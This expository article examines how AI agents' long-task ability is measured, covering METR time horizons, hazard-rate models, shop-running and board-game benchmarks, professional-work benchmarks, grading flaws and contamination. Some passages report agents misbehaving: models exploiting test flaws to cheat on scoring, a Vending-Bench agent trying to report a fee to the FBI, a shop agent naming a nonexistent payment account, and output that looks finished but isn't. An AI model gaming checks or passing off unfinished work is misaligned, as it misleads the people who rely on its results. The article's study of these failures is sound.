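With a 1% error rate, the results are:

| Share of errors repaired | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
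| 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

Repairing nine in ten errors has the same effect as making a tenth as many. But the formula doesn't count the steps that repairs take, and an agent that misdiagnoses an error can spend many steps making things worse.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than performing single steps. The February 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) still listed recovery from basic errors in longer workflows among the weaknesses of leading systems. Both judgements predate the leading models of late 2026.

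### How METR measures a time horizon

The number of steps is a poor measure of a task's length, because one agent may write a whole program in a single step and another may take twenty. METR instead uses the time a person takes to complete the task, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure.

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so successes of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that people typically made about four attempts at each of the suite's 228 tasks. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timing and used an expert's estimate.

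An agent then attempts each task six times with tools, and a program scores the results. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which relates the agent's chance of success $p$ to the task length $t$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

The 50% horizon is the task length at which the right-hand side equals 0. The 80% horizon is the length at which it equals $\ln 4$ (about 1.39), because the odds of success are then four to one. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by $e^{-\beta}$, so the slope $\beta$ determines how quickly performance falls.

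A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, so an agent couldn't reach a 1,000-hour horizon that way. A typical long task, as METR uses the term, is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

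### A constant chance of failure

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simpler curve than METR's. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of a fatal error is the same for every minute of human working time. An agent's success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon $T_{50}$ as its half-life:

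$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Setting $S(t)$ to any required success rate $q$ gives the matching horizon:

$$T_q = T_{50}\,\frac{\ln q}{\ln 0.5}$$

The 80% horizon is therefore 0.322 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which is well within the margin of error.

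The constant-hazard model fits Claude Opus 4.5 much less well. Claude's 50% horizon on METR's original task suite was 289 minutes, the "4 hours and 50 minutes" discussed in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). The constant-hazard model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR estimated 27 minutes.

METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve, so the mismatch reflects the curve's slope. The two horizons imply that each doubling of task length halved the odds of success for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but cut them by only a third for Claude Opus 4.5. The newer model did unusually well on long tasks for a model that already failed a fifth of the time on 27-minute tasks.

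Ord has since abandoned the constant hazard rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. This curve has one more parameter, $k$, and can be written as

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}$$

If $k=1$, the hazard rate is constant. If $k$ is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly near 0.6, and 0.37 for people. These values make a large difference away from the 50% horizon:

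| | $k=1$ | $k=0.6$ (typical agent) | $k=0.37$ (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at twice the 50% horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Success at ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |
| 80% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 99% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | 0.0145 | 0.0009 | 0.00001 |

With $k=0.6$, the predicted 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 is 44 minutes, which is closer to 27 minutes but still too long. A $k$ of 0.48 would give 27 minutes. But Hamilton's fit gave this model a $k$ similar to that of other agents. This puzzled Ord, who suspects that the data for any single model are too noisy to settle the matter.

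The bottom row of the table is a reason to distrust all such extrapolations. $k=0.37$ implies a 99% horizon of about a fifth of a second for someone with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes. Hamilton also found that METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, and it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish them, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

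### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

A hazard rate may fall because tasks differ in difficulty, even if agents don't become more reliable as they work. Ord noted in a 2025 footnote that two tasks that take a person equally long can differ in difficulty for an AI system. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard rate on every task, but its half-life is 30 minutes on half of the tasks and 24 hours on the rest. Its overall 50% horizon is then about 123 minutes and its 80% horizon about 21 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.17, instead of the 0.32 expected if all tasks shared one constant hazard rate, even though the hazard rate never changes during a task.

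METR's results for GPT-5 show how much a model's success can vary between tasks of similar length. The model had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. In six runs at each task that takes people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, all six would have had the same result on only about 3% of the tasks.

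The fits are also based only on whether the agent succeeded and how long the task takes a person, not on when a run went wrong. To show that agents become less likely to make a fatal error as a run continues, researchers would need to find when that error occurred in each failed run, for example by having programmers read the logs.

Evidence from work inside OpenAI supports the same conclusion. *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks on their own, and 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks. Under a constant hazard rate, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so 46% should have fallen to about 21%. But success also varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, so a different mix of tasks in the two length ranges could easily explain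 the smaller decline.

People's success rates also fall more slowly than a constant hazard predicts. In METR's data, people completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half. A constant hazard would then imply 6% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was over 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better than AI models at repairing failed steps. He also notes that the human curve pools people of different ability, which would flatten it in the same way as pooling easy and hard tasks.

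### Where the horizon estimates become unreliable

Long tasks are expensive to build and to time, so the suite has few of them. After METR enlarged it in January 2026, only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Cotra (2026) adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had to guess the human times more often for long tasks than for short ones. She gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Given that interval, the model could fail at most full-day tasks or usually complete a week's work.

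In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. When an agent solves nearly every task in the suite, its time horizon lies somewhere beyond the longest tasks, so the estimate comes largely from extrapolating the fitted curve.

The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, points out that METR averages only successful attempts. If one engineer finishes in three hours and another gives up after eight, the task counts as a three-hour task. Taking failed attempts into account raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. This correction may not be right for every failure, since people can give up for reasons unrelated to the task's length. METR thinks its times may be too long in another respect, because its contractors lack the background a professional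 has in a familiar project.

Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which predicted unseen results better. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task in the suite was barely harder for AI than a 5-minute one, and going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes lies in this flat stretch, where a small change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot. This may partly explain why the 27-minute figure looked so strange.

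Scorers must also judge how to treat cheating, because a model can sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the test. METR searches for such runs with language models and keywords, and several people then review them and decide on the score. METR's estimated horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol is shorter if the cheating runs count as failures than if they count as successes or are excluded. Counting them as failures makes sense for predicting useful work, but a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly.

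METR has begun to replace the suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published its newest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that take people far longer and others that are more open-ended. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

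Task length may not explain either result. A good evaluation requires judgement from the start, and a model could choose a poor idea in the first minute and then carry it out for days without error.

### When earlier errors cause later ones

Benchmarks of long tasks mix planning, knowledge and execution. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) isolated execution by giving models the plan and all the knowledge they needed. Each model received a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. In every turn it saw some of the words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. Small models with near-perfect accuracy on a single turn still went wrong much sooner than large ones, and accuracy per turn fell as the task went on.

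The assumption that errors are independent was wrong. When Sinha and colleagues put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models became more likely to make a mistake on the next turn. The researchers call this self-conditioning. It may come from training models to predict text, because the most plausible continuation of a record full of errors is often another error.

Using a larger model did not reduce self-conditioning, but a reasoning mode largely removed it. Reasoning also let models execute many more steps in a single turn, and GPT-5 managed more than 1,000. Newer models appear to have kept this strength, since Claude Sonnet 5 could keep a running total far beyond its counting capacity in Dai and Fan's tests. In both experiments, however, the model could write down the total after each step.

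Self-conditioning matters only when the agent can recover from an error, because the first mistake then raises the chance of a second before the agent has fixed the first. In the earlier formula for recovery, $e$ would rise with every error still in the record. Restarting from a summary helps only if the summary leaves out the mistake.

A wrong sum is easy to correct once someone points it out, but an agent's record of a real project contains abandoned plans and untested assumptions, and it may be unclear which of these are errors.

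### Running a shop

Several experiments have tested planning over weeks or months by putting a model in charge of a small business. In the original Vending-Bench, which Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs published in February 2025, an agent started with $500 and ran a simulated vending machine. It had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and pay a daily fee of $2. None of these steps is difficult. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned more on average than the single human participant, but even its business collapsed in some runs.

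The collapses often began with a small factual mistake, such as treating an order as delivered before it had arrived. The agent then tried to stock the machine with goods it didn't have. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded to falling sales by declaring the business closed. When the daily fee continued, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a financial crime. Checking the inventory would have stopped the episode at the start. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and the model's context window filling up, so forgetting alone doesn't explain them.

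Later models did much better. In Vending-Bench 2, which simulates a full year, Gemini 3 Pro turned $500 into about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn roughly $63,000. These models no longer usually broke down, but they missed most of the available profit. Both predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so their results don't show how large the gap is now.

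Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same thing with real goods in Project Vend. For about a month in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It found suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money. It sold metal cubes below cost, told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost about $15. Staff repeatedly talked it into giving discounts. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees, who got 25% off, it announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

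The discounts differ from the accumulated errors in the opening calculation because the model repeatedly made the same poor decision, rather than failing by chance on one of many steps. Even when it reached a correct conclusion about that decision, it didn't change what it did next. Training may have contributed, because rewarding a model for being helpful in conversation can encourage it to grant a customer's request.

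In a second phase, reported in December 2025, Anthropic used newer Claude models and gave them better tools, including a system for customer records and procedures for checking costs before quoting a price. The shop largely stopped losing money. Since the models and the tools changed together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Employees could still mislead the agent. One persuaded it to consider a contract fixing the future price of onions, which a 1958 US law forbids.

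### Learning a board game

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests whether an agent gets better with practice, whereas running a shop tests whether it can keep going. Earthborne Rangers is a card-based game in which a player explores a wilderness and completes missions. Epoch AI chose it because it is obscure, so models are unlikely to have learned good strategies in training, and because it needs little spatial reasoning, so poor vision isn't the main obstacle.

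A model plays the first five days of the game's campaign ten times. Each playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours and has 21 objectives, which the player has to discover. The first eight playthroughs are for practice, and the score is the better of the last two. The model can keep a folder of notes. Whenever its working text reaches a limit, usually 250,000 tokens, software condenses it into a summary, and only the notes and the summary carry over.

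In Epoch AI's first experiments in July 2026, scores stayed roughly flat no matter how many times the models played. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark that month, found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategies and left contradictions uncorrected. Epoch AI also saw models repeatedly try the same strategies. This resembles self-conditioning, though a model might equally repeat a strategy because it never produced a better one.

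Epoch AI measures learning by comparing a model's result after ten playthroughs with its result when it gets only two and has to score at once. At the time of the audit, the difference was either negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three. The claim that models can't learn from experience in this game was out of date within about three months.

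GPT-6 Astra brought the largest jump in scores. After its release, Epoch AI began to see average scores above the median person's and occasional scores equal to the best person's. Part of the jump came from a card that lets a player avoid most of the planning around fatigue and travel. Earlier models had used the card without working out how to exploit it, though the best human player had worked it out. Epoch AI banned the card in September so that scores would depend less on one discovery. The ban makes sense for measuring broad skill, but finding the card's full value was also a kind of learning.

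The comparison with humans is rough. Epoch AI recruited 15 people through personal and professional contacts. Their experience with the game varied, and two dropped out. The best player completed all 21 objectives. The human learning scores compare each person's final two playthroughs with their first two, which they knew didn't count, so the scores may exaggerate how much people learned, although Epoch AI saw nobody treat the early games as throwaways.

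### Whether notes can replace learning

People change as they practise, but the adjustable numbers in a language model normally stay fixed after training. An agent can use on Tuesday what it worked out on Monday only if that information is in its current text or in a file. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in a 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, that this is a major obstacle to useful AI workers. He compared the situation to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one failed attempt and giving written notes to the next beginner, and argued that no notes would be good enough to teach someone to play.

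The usual reply is that an AI system doesn't need to learn the way people do, because it can write notes, keep months of correspondence in a long context, or work in a harness that retrieves the right file when needed. A new employee also relies on manuals and records but, unlike an AI system, can't read a thousand pages before every decision.

Some evidence supports the reply. Two systems adapted to unfamiliar tasks through text alone. Claude Opus 5.5 gained its five objectives without any change to the network, and GPT-6 Astra did far better at the ARC-AGI-3 games when the harness let it keep its reasoning.

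Keeping more text doesn't always help. When Epoch AI let models keep about 90% of their full context instead of compacting at 250,000 tokens, Claude Fable 5 gained 11.9 percentage points in the board game, or about two and a half objectives, while GPT-5.5 lost 13.3 points. Long records mix useful facts with outdated plans and failed attempts, and a model has to pick out what still applies. Epoch AI also tried 18 playthroughs, but dropped the longer runs because the extra practice had little effect.

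Notes are also of limited use when the next step depends on the whole record, as in Dai and Fan's example of a research hypothesis. An agent can't stop such work and resume it later from a short note.

Training a model further on its own experience would avoid the need for notes, but it can damage skills the model already has. A company would also have to either keep a separate version of the model for each customer or let one customer's data affect the model everyone uses.

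The board game could help separate these problems. Epoch AI's strategy guide for it recommends a particular deck and lists the steps an expert would take. An experimenter could give one copy of a model this guide, give another only its own notes, and train a third further on its past games. If the model played expertly with the guide but not with its own notes, its weakness would be in writing notes, a skill that seems to be improving quickly. If only the training worked, Patel's comparison with the saxophone would apply even to a game made almost entirely of text.

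## From benchmark scores to finished work

The rules of Earthborne Rangers stay the same however long a game lasts, and anyone can count the objectives a player has completed. Few jobs have such fixed rules or such an easy measure of success. A client who orders a logo may not know what she wants until she has seen a few she dislikes. The designer has to ask questions, find out what the company used before, and start again when the marketing director overrules the client. No program can reliably check whether the finished logo is good.

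To turn a job like this into a benchmark task, researchers have to settle most of these matters in advance. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews three benchmarks based on professional work. In all three, the system receives a single prompt, works alone and hands in its output. In one task from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote. The system gets the customer's request and a price list, and can look up the relevant health standards online. A real account manager might also need to know that this customer pays late or that the prices are about to change.

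Researchers can build some of the disorder of real work into benchmarks. APEX-Agents, a benchmark of tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law, mixes the relevant files with duplicates and unrelated projects. HiL-Bench tests whether agents notice that information is missing and ask the right questions. On Scale Labs' October 2026 leaderboard for HiL-Bench, Muse Wonder 1.0 led with 79.7%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3%.

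The newest models can also work from a vague goal. Ethan Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes how the model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sales reps about planned park and water projects. It then read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. The model made many decisions that a benchmark task would have specified in advance, but whether they were good depends on whether the business earns the $20,000, which could take up to a year to find out.

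### How the mix of tasks changes a score

Even a realistic benchmark can mislead a company whose work has a different mix of tasks. Suppose that a system succeeds at 90% of type A tasks and 50% of type B tasks. A benchmark that weights them equally reports

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.70$$

If 80% of a firm's work is type B, the same system succeeds at only

$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.58$$

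A firm with the opposite mix would get 82%. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, calls this an exposure effect. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, concludes that a system does worse in use than on a benchmark exactly when an organisation relies most on the tasks that the system handles worst. To write this as a formula, let $w_i$ be task type $i$'s share of the firm's work, $b_i$ its share of the benchmark and $\ell_i$ the system's failure rate on it. The firm's failure rate then exceeds the benchmark's by

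$$\sum_i (w_i - b_i)\,\ell_i$$

In the example, this is $(0.2-0.5)\times 0.1 + (0.8-0.5)\times 0.5 = 0.12$, the 12 points between 70% and 58%.

The mix also determines which improvements are worth paying for. Raising the success rate on either type by 10 points adds 5 points to the benchmark score. But it adds 8 points to the firm's overall success rate if the improvement is on type B, and only 2 if it is on type A. Gans therefore recommends that AI providers publish results by task category, so that organisations can apply their own weights.

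*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) offers a reason why users might run into a system's weak spots more often than an average suggests. The model arranges all possible tasks along a line. The correct answer drifts randomly along it, so neighbouring tasks have similar answers and distant ones may not. The AI has the correct answer at randomly scattered points, with an average of $\lambda$ points per unit of length, and makes the best possible estimate in between. Users can't see where these points are. The AI's expected squared error is zero at each point and largest halfway between two neighbouring points, and it averages $X/6$ across a gap of length $X$.

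Gans compares this to crossing a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a walker covers 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is

$$0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 8 = 6.8\ \text{metres}$$

The effect is larger when the points are scattered randomly. The average gap is $1/\lambda$, but a randomly chosen task is more likely to fall in a long gap, so the gap it falls in averages $2/\lambda$. Users therefore experience an average error of $1/(3\lambda)$, twice what the average gap implies. Someone who can tolerate only a smaller error should not use the system without knowing where the gaps are. Training on more data shortens every gap, but users still spend most of their time in the longer ones. A user who knows where the gaps are can do better by using the AI only in the short ones.

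The doubling depends on the benchmark giving every gap equal weight and on knowledge being scattered at random. A benchmark that sampled tasks from real use would already show the error that users experience, and developers can train on what their customers ask for most. The 70% and 58% in the simpler example don't depend on either assumption, but they do depend on the firm giving the system all of its work. A firm that knows the system is poor at type B tasks can leave those to its staff.

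### Partial credit and finished tasks

Scores also depend on how a benchmark treats unfinished work. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether agents can operate a computer, the best system in June 2026 fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% for that later model, but this figure includes partial credit. A system that completed only 20.6% of the tasks would get the same score if it earned about 65% of the marks on the rest:

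$$0.206 + 0.794 \times 0.655 \approx 0.726$$

The two figures are therefore compatible with no improvement at all in finishing tasks, and also with a very large one.

Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a benchmark of 122 professional tasks, reports both a pass rate and a score that includes partial credit. Gemini 4 Carbon passes 45.9% of the tasks but scores 77.4%. If a pass earns full marks, the model averages 58% on the tasks it doesn't pass. The two measures can also rank systems differently. Claude Opus 5.5 passes one more task than GPT-6 Astra but scores lower, 71.6% against 73.1%.

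Partial credit makes sense when someone can finish the job. A report with one bad chapter still saves its editor time, while an app that won't open may be worth nothing. Requiring perfection can be misleading too, because small risks of error add up over a long checklist just as they do over a long task. An agent that met each of 70 independent criteria 95% of the time would meet all of them in only about 3% of attempts, even if most of the misses were trivial. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra met every criterion in 31% of attempts on GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about professional documents.

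### Tests closer to paid work

Four recent benchmarks use tasks that resemble paid work, but each reports something different:

| | Tasks | What the score means | Leading result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | Share of projects done at least as well as the freelancer did them | 41.3%, Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) |
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | Share of comparisons with a professional's work that the AI wins or ties | 84.9%, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
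| Multimodal Knowledge Agent | 200 tasks with drawings, schematics and scans | Weighted share of the harder criteria met | 57%, Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) |
| Epoch Automation Reports | Regular work of Epoch AI's staff | Average rubric score | 65%, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra (October 2026) |

The agents had tools in all four.

The Remote Labor Index is the most directly connected to a market, because clients had already paid freelancers for its projects. The projects include animated advertisements, floor plans and product designs, and took the freelancers 29 hours on average. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* explains that three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this figure means little if it dates from the benchmark's launch, when nearly every project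 failed. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time.

At that launch in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The 41.3% comes from a ranking of 10 November 2026, reported in Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 21.3%, so a single model had almost doubled the record.

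The agents also got more time, software and feedback. Brand and Burnham report that agents in the first evaluations had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July 2026, they had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. A second agent also criticised each draft as a demanding client would. Some of the improvement therefore comes from the harness. But Claude Opus 4.5 already had a longer time limit and more software and scored only about 4%, so those two changes can't explain much of the later rise.

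The July results include work that looks finished but isn't. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, while the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed. Anyone who opened the 3D file could see this, but an AI judge that can't operate the software well may never open it. The Center for AI Safety built such a judge and calibrated it on older models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators accepted 6.3% and 8.3%.

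The models' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the time freelancers needed for a project increased, so a time horizon can't describe a model's performance on these projects. Models finished some digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a real-time game. Longer tasks do tend to be harder in software, which makes up most of METR's suite.

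The 41.3% score can't be read as the share of remote work that AI can do, because the projects come from only 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance platform Upwork and exclude anything that requires talking to the client or waiting months to judge the result. The median project cost $200. According to Welingelichte Kringen, models have most trouble with projects whose many files must be consistent with each other, such as a 3D model of a house that has to be right from every side.

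GDPval gives a much more favourable picture. Its tasks take professionals about seven hours, and most involve research and writing. Other professionals compare the AI's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of the comparisons, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 with 80.3%. If 14% of comparisons were ties, as they were for GPT-5.2 Pro, two equally good professionals would each win 43%, and so win or tie 57%. GPT-5.5 therefore performed well above the professionals' level on these tasks. It is less clear whether the judges valued what a paying client would, or were partly impressed by a polished appearance.

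Newer models aren't always better at this work. On Artificial Analysis' version of GDPval, GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on Elo, a rating system from chess. With that gap, Astra would win about 44% of direct comparisons with Sol. Astra may have scored lower because it took fewer turns per task, 24 compared with Sol's 45.

Google DeepMind's Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark requires agents to turn complex visual files into reports, slides, spreadsheets and marked-up images. Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026) explains that each task has about 70 criteria, some basic and others designed to separate strong models. Only the harder criteria count toward the headline score, so Claude Fable 5.2's 57% excludes the checks that models usually pass. It is also not the share of tasks the model finished, which could be far lower. Another language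 model, GPT-6 Luna, grades the work. The overestimates on the Remote Labor Index are a reason for caution, although checking a specific criterion is easier than judging whether a client would accept the whole job.

No model came first in all ten industries. Claude Fable 5.2 led or tied in five, including engineering and finance, while Gemini 4 Carbon led in healthcare and Gemini 4 Argon in science. As Gans describes, a hospital and an engineering firm might reasonably choose different models. Cost could matter more than these rankings. Fable cost $31.97 per task, while GPT-6.1 Sol cost $1.11 and scored within 10 points of Fable.

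Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write that these tasks require a model to gather context and use the same standards as human work. The two leading models scored 65% on average. In November, Hong tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. One small research organisation can't represent the whole economy, and its staff were judging attempts to replace them. But they also knew what the work was for, which outside evaluators often don't.

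Research is an even harder test, because a plausible experiment can answer the wrong question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) describes two case studies in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers turned out similarly. A benchmark that checked only the engineering might have counted these attempts as successes. But two cases can't establish a failure rate, and the original authors may have favoured their own approach to the question.

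### When a benchmark understates a model

A low score can also result from flaws in the benchmark or its grading. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine answers that six benchmarks had marked wrong. The physicists judged whether the model had made a mistake, the grader had rejected a correct answer, or the question or its official solution was defective. In the three benchmarks that drew on public exercises and exams, only four of 152 supposed errors were mistakes by the model.

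One question asked for the tension in a rope around three balls. GPT-5.6 Sol answered $P/(3\sqrt6)$, where $P$ is the weight of a ball. The official solution was $\sqrt6\,P/18$, which is the same number. The grading program compared the form of the two expressions and gave the model zero.

Ansari and colleagues then repaired or removed the flawed questions and graded the answers again. These are GPT-5.6 Sol's average scores over repeated attempts on the three benchmarks that experts had written from scratch:

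| | Original score | Corrected score | Questions before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 47.3% | 78.7% | 202 → 116 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% | 87.2% | 50 → 49 |
| CritPt | 32.3% | 87.5% | 70 → 54 |

The first row is the weakest evidence because the physicists reviewed only HLE-Physics questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt in an earlier run, so they could not find flaws that had raised its score. Removing 86 questions that a model always fails would raise its score from 47.3% to 82% without changing any grades. Removing them is right if they are defective, but the corrected score is then likely to be somewhat too high.

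The result for CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, is more convincing. The physicists kept all but one of the questions, repaired 29 of them and used the same grader before and after the repairs. On CritPt, they graded the model's answers to 56 questions in their original form against their own solutions, and it scored 82.6%. Even if it had failed all 14 questions they didn't examine, it would have scored 66%, twice the original figure.

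Software tests can be just as unfair. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real projects. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that reject correct solutions.

Both audits cover problems with definite answers. They are good evidence that models are better at physics exercises and bug fixes than their scores suggested, but they don't affect the results on freelance projects, where people compared the finished work.

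### When a model has seen the answers

A model is contaminated if its training data included a benchmark's questions or answers. Contamination can raise the model's score on that benchmark, because training on a published solution makes the model more likely to produce that solution again, even if it couldn't have worked it out.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models were given only a description of a bug and had to name the file containing it. They succeeded far more often with projects in the original SWE-bench than with other projects, which suggests that they remembered the code. Some of the benchmark's descriptions also gave away the solution, and some of its tests accepted incorrect fixes. Researchers have estimated that these two faults inflated success rates severalfold.

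OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that leading models had also seen some of its problems in training. If an unfair test accepts only the fix that the project's programmers chose, a model that remembers the published fix passes, while one that works out a different correct fix fails. The highest scores may then go to the models that remember the benchmark best, and no single correction can make a score a measure of skill.

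Keeping the tasks private makes it harder for agents to look up the answers. Scale Labs has published only 10 of the 240 Remote Labor Index projects, and it blocks websites where agents might find the freelancers' work. Brand and Burnham warn that copies may still exist elsewhere. They also found that about 5% of GDPval's published tasks are set at a time that has since passed. One asks for a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and an agent with web access can now look up what happened.

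## Is progress exponential, uneven or both?

A flawed benchmark can still show whether models are improving if its flaws affect old and new models alike. Several measures of AI ability have grown roughly exponentially, multiplying by about the same factor in each equal period. But people who call AI progress exponential may mean that an overall measure of ability grows this way, that every ability grows at the same rate, or that the growth will continue. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others.

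Suppose a system has a time horizon of one hour in both programming and driving, and that the horizon doubles every 4 months in programming but every 20 months in driving. After 20 months, the horizons are 32 hours and 2 hours. Their geometric mean has grown from one hour to eight, so it has doubled every 6.7 months. On a logarithmic scale, this average rises in a straight line, although neither ability grows at that rate and the gap between them keeps widening.

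### How fast the overall measures grow

METR's original analysis, from March 2025, found that the 50% time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The update that METR published in January 2026 gives a faster rate for recent years:

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
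| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Later estimates of the doubling time are longer than 89 days. Newsroom America gives four months, as did the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic in mid-2026. Doubling every four months amounts to eightfold growth in a year.

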